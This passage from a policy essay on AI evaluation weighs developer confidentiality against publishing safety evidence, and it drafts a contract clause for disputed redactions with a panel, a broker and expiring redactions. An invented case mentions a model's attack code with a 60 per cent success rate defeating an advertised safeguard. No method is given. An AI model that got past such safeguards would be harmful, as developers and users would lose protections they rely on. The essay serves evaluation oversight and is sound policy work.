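The developer's argument for confidentiality is strongest for a report like this one, on how one company doubled its pace of AI research. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing that account could make things worse. Anthropic also argues that malicious actors could use some of the information in its safety work, and that deep access for evaluators lets the public benefit from information that can't safely be published. A developer that expected its secrets to get out would show evaluators less, so evaluators and the public would both learn less.

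The critics answer that an expert's verdict is a poor substitute for evidence when experts disagree about how to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra thinks outsiders should have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their scientific judgement. Publishing the evidence would let companies learn safety methods from one another, which is legally and socially difficult for competitors to do privately. It would also bring in scientists who do not profit from faster AI development, and expose weak or overly friendly evaluators who could otherwise hide behind a confident summary.

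The two sides are partly talking about different evidence. Cotra's first benefit applies mostly to information that helps rivals to be safer, such as how a developer caught a misbehaving model. Anthropic's objection applies mostly to information that helps rivals to race, such as how a developer trains models faster. Unfortunately, the same document often contains both, and Cotra accepts that redactions for intellectual property will make perfect transparency impossible.

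Researchers can often report the size of an effect without revealing its cause. For example, a reader can learn that research has sped up by a factor of 1.97 without learning what the engineers changed. Developers should therefore have to offer a less detailed version of a passage before they delete it. This will not always work, because readers will find it hard to check a number without knowing the method behind it.

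### Whether a broker could decide disputed redactions

In the invented case, the developer wants to remove the model's attack code, its size, the 60 per cent success rate and the failure of the advertised safeguard from the postdoc's paper. A neutral judge would probably remove the code, because it could hurt outsiders, and the size, because the conclusions do not depend on it. The success rate should stay because it is the main finding. The safeguard's failure should also stay, although the judge might delay the details until the developer had repaired it.

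The broker seems well suited to judge disputes over redactions. It knows the protocol, may already hold the transcripts, and would see enough disputes to treat developers consistently. It could also notice if one developer redacted three times as much as the others.

A developer that loses a ruling by the broker can take its business elsewhere. The broker also may not know enough about training methods to tell a valuable secret from an embarrassing one. If it orders publication of a passage that proves to be worth $40 million to a competitor, it has only $13 million to cover the mistake. Nobody can withdraw the passage once people have read it, whereas a wrongly withheld passage can still be published later.

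An independent panel like the one that hears serious misuse cases would be a better judge, with the broker supplying the documents. For the invented case, the clause might say:

> The Developer may redact only information listed in Schedule 4, and shall give its reasons within ten working days of receiving the report. If the Researcher objects, the Panel shall decide within a further ten working days whether the information is listed and whether a less detailed version could replace it. Meanwhile, the Researcher may publish the rest, and may state what kind of evidence is missing and how far the conclusions depend on it.

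The list in Schedule 4 has to be more specific than "commercially sensitive". It could name training methods, model architecture, computing resources and working attack code. The panel may also have to settle the wording of the researcher's statement about missing evidence, because METR had difficulty describing some redactions. Panel members and the broker would need protection from claims over an honest ruling, or few people would serve.

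Some developers will refuse to let any outsider order publication of their most valuable secrets. Anthropic would not show its redacted evidence even to a parliamentary committee, so it would be unlikely to let a panel of three publish it. Such developers might accept a weaker version in which the panel can overrule them on everything except a short list of core secrets. For those secrets, the panel would read the redacted passage and publish an opinion on whether the redaction was justified and whether the remaining evidence supported the conclusion. Readers would still not see the redacted evidence, but they would have a second expert view.

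Redactions should also expire. One of OpenAI's 2025 excerpts ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. A brokered agreement could require the developer to renew each redaction every year and explain why the information is still sensitive. Until the redactions expire, the broker could keep the unredacted report and show it in confidence to regulators or legislators named in the agreement. Under that arrangement, Byrne's committee could have asked the broker for the report, and Anthropic would have had to decide before METR started writing whether to allow such requests.
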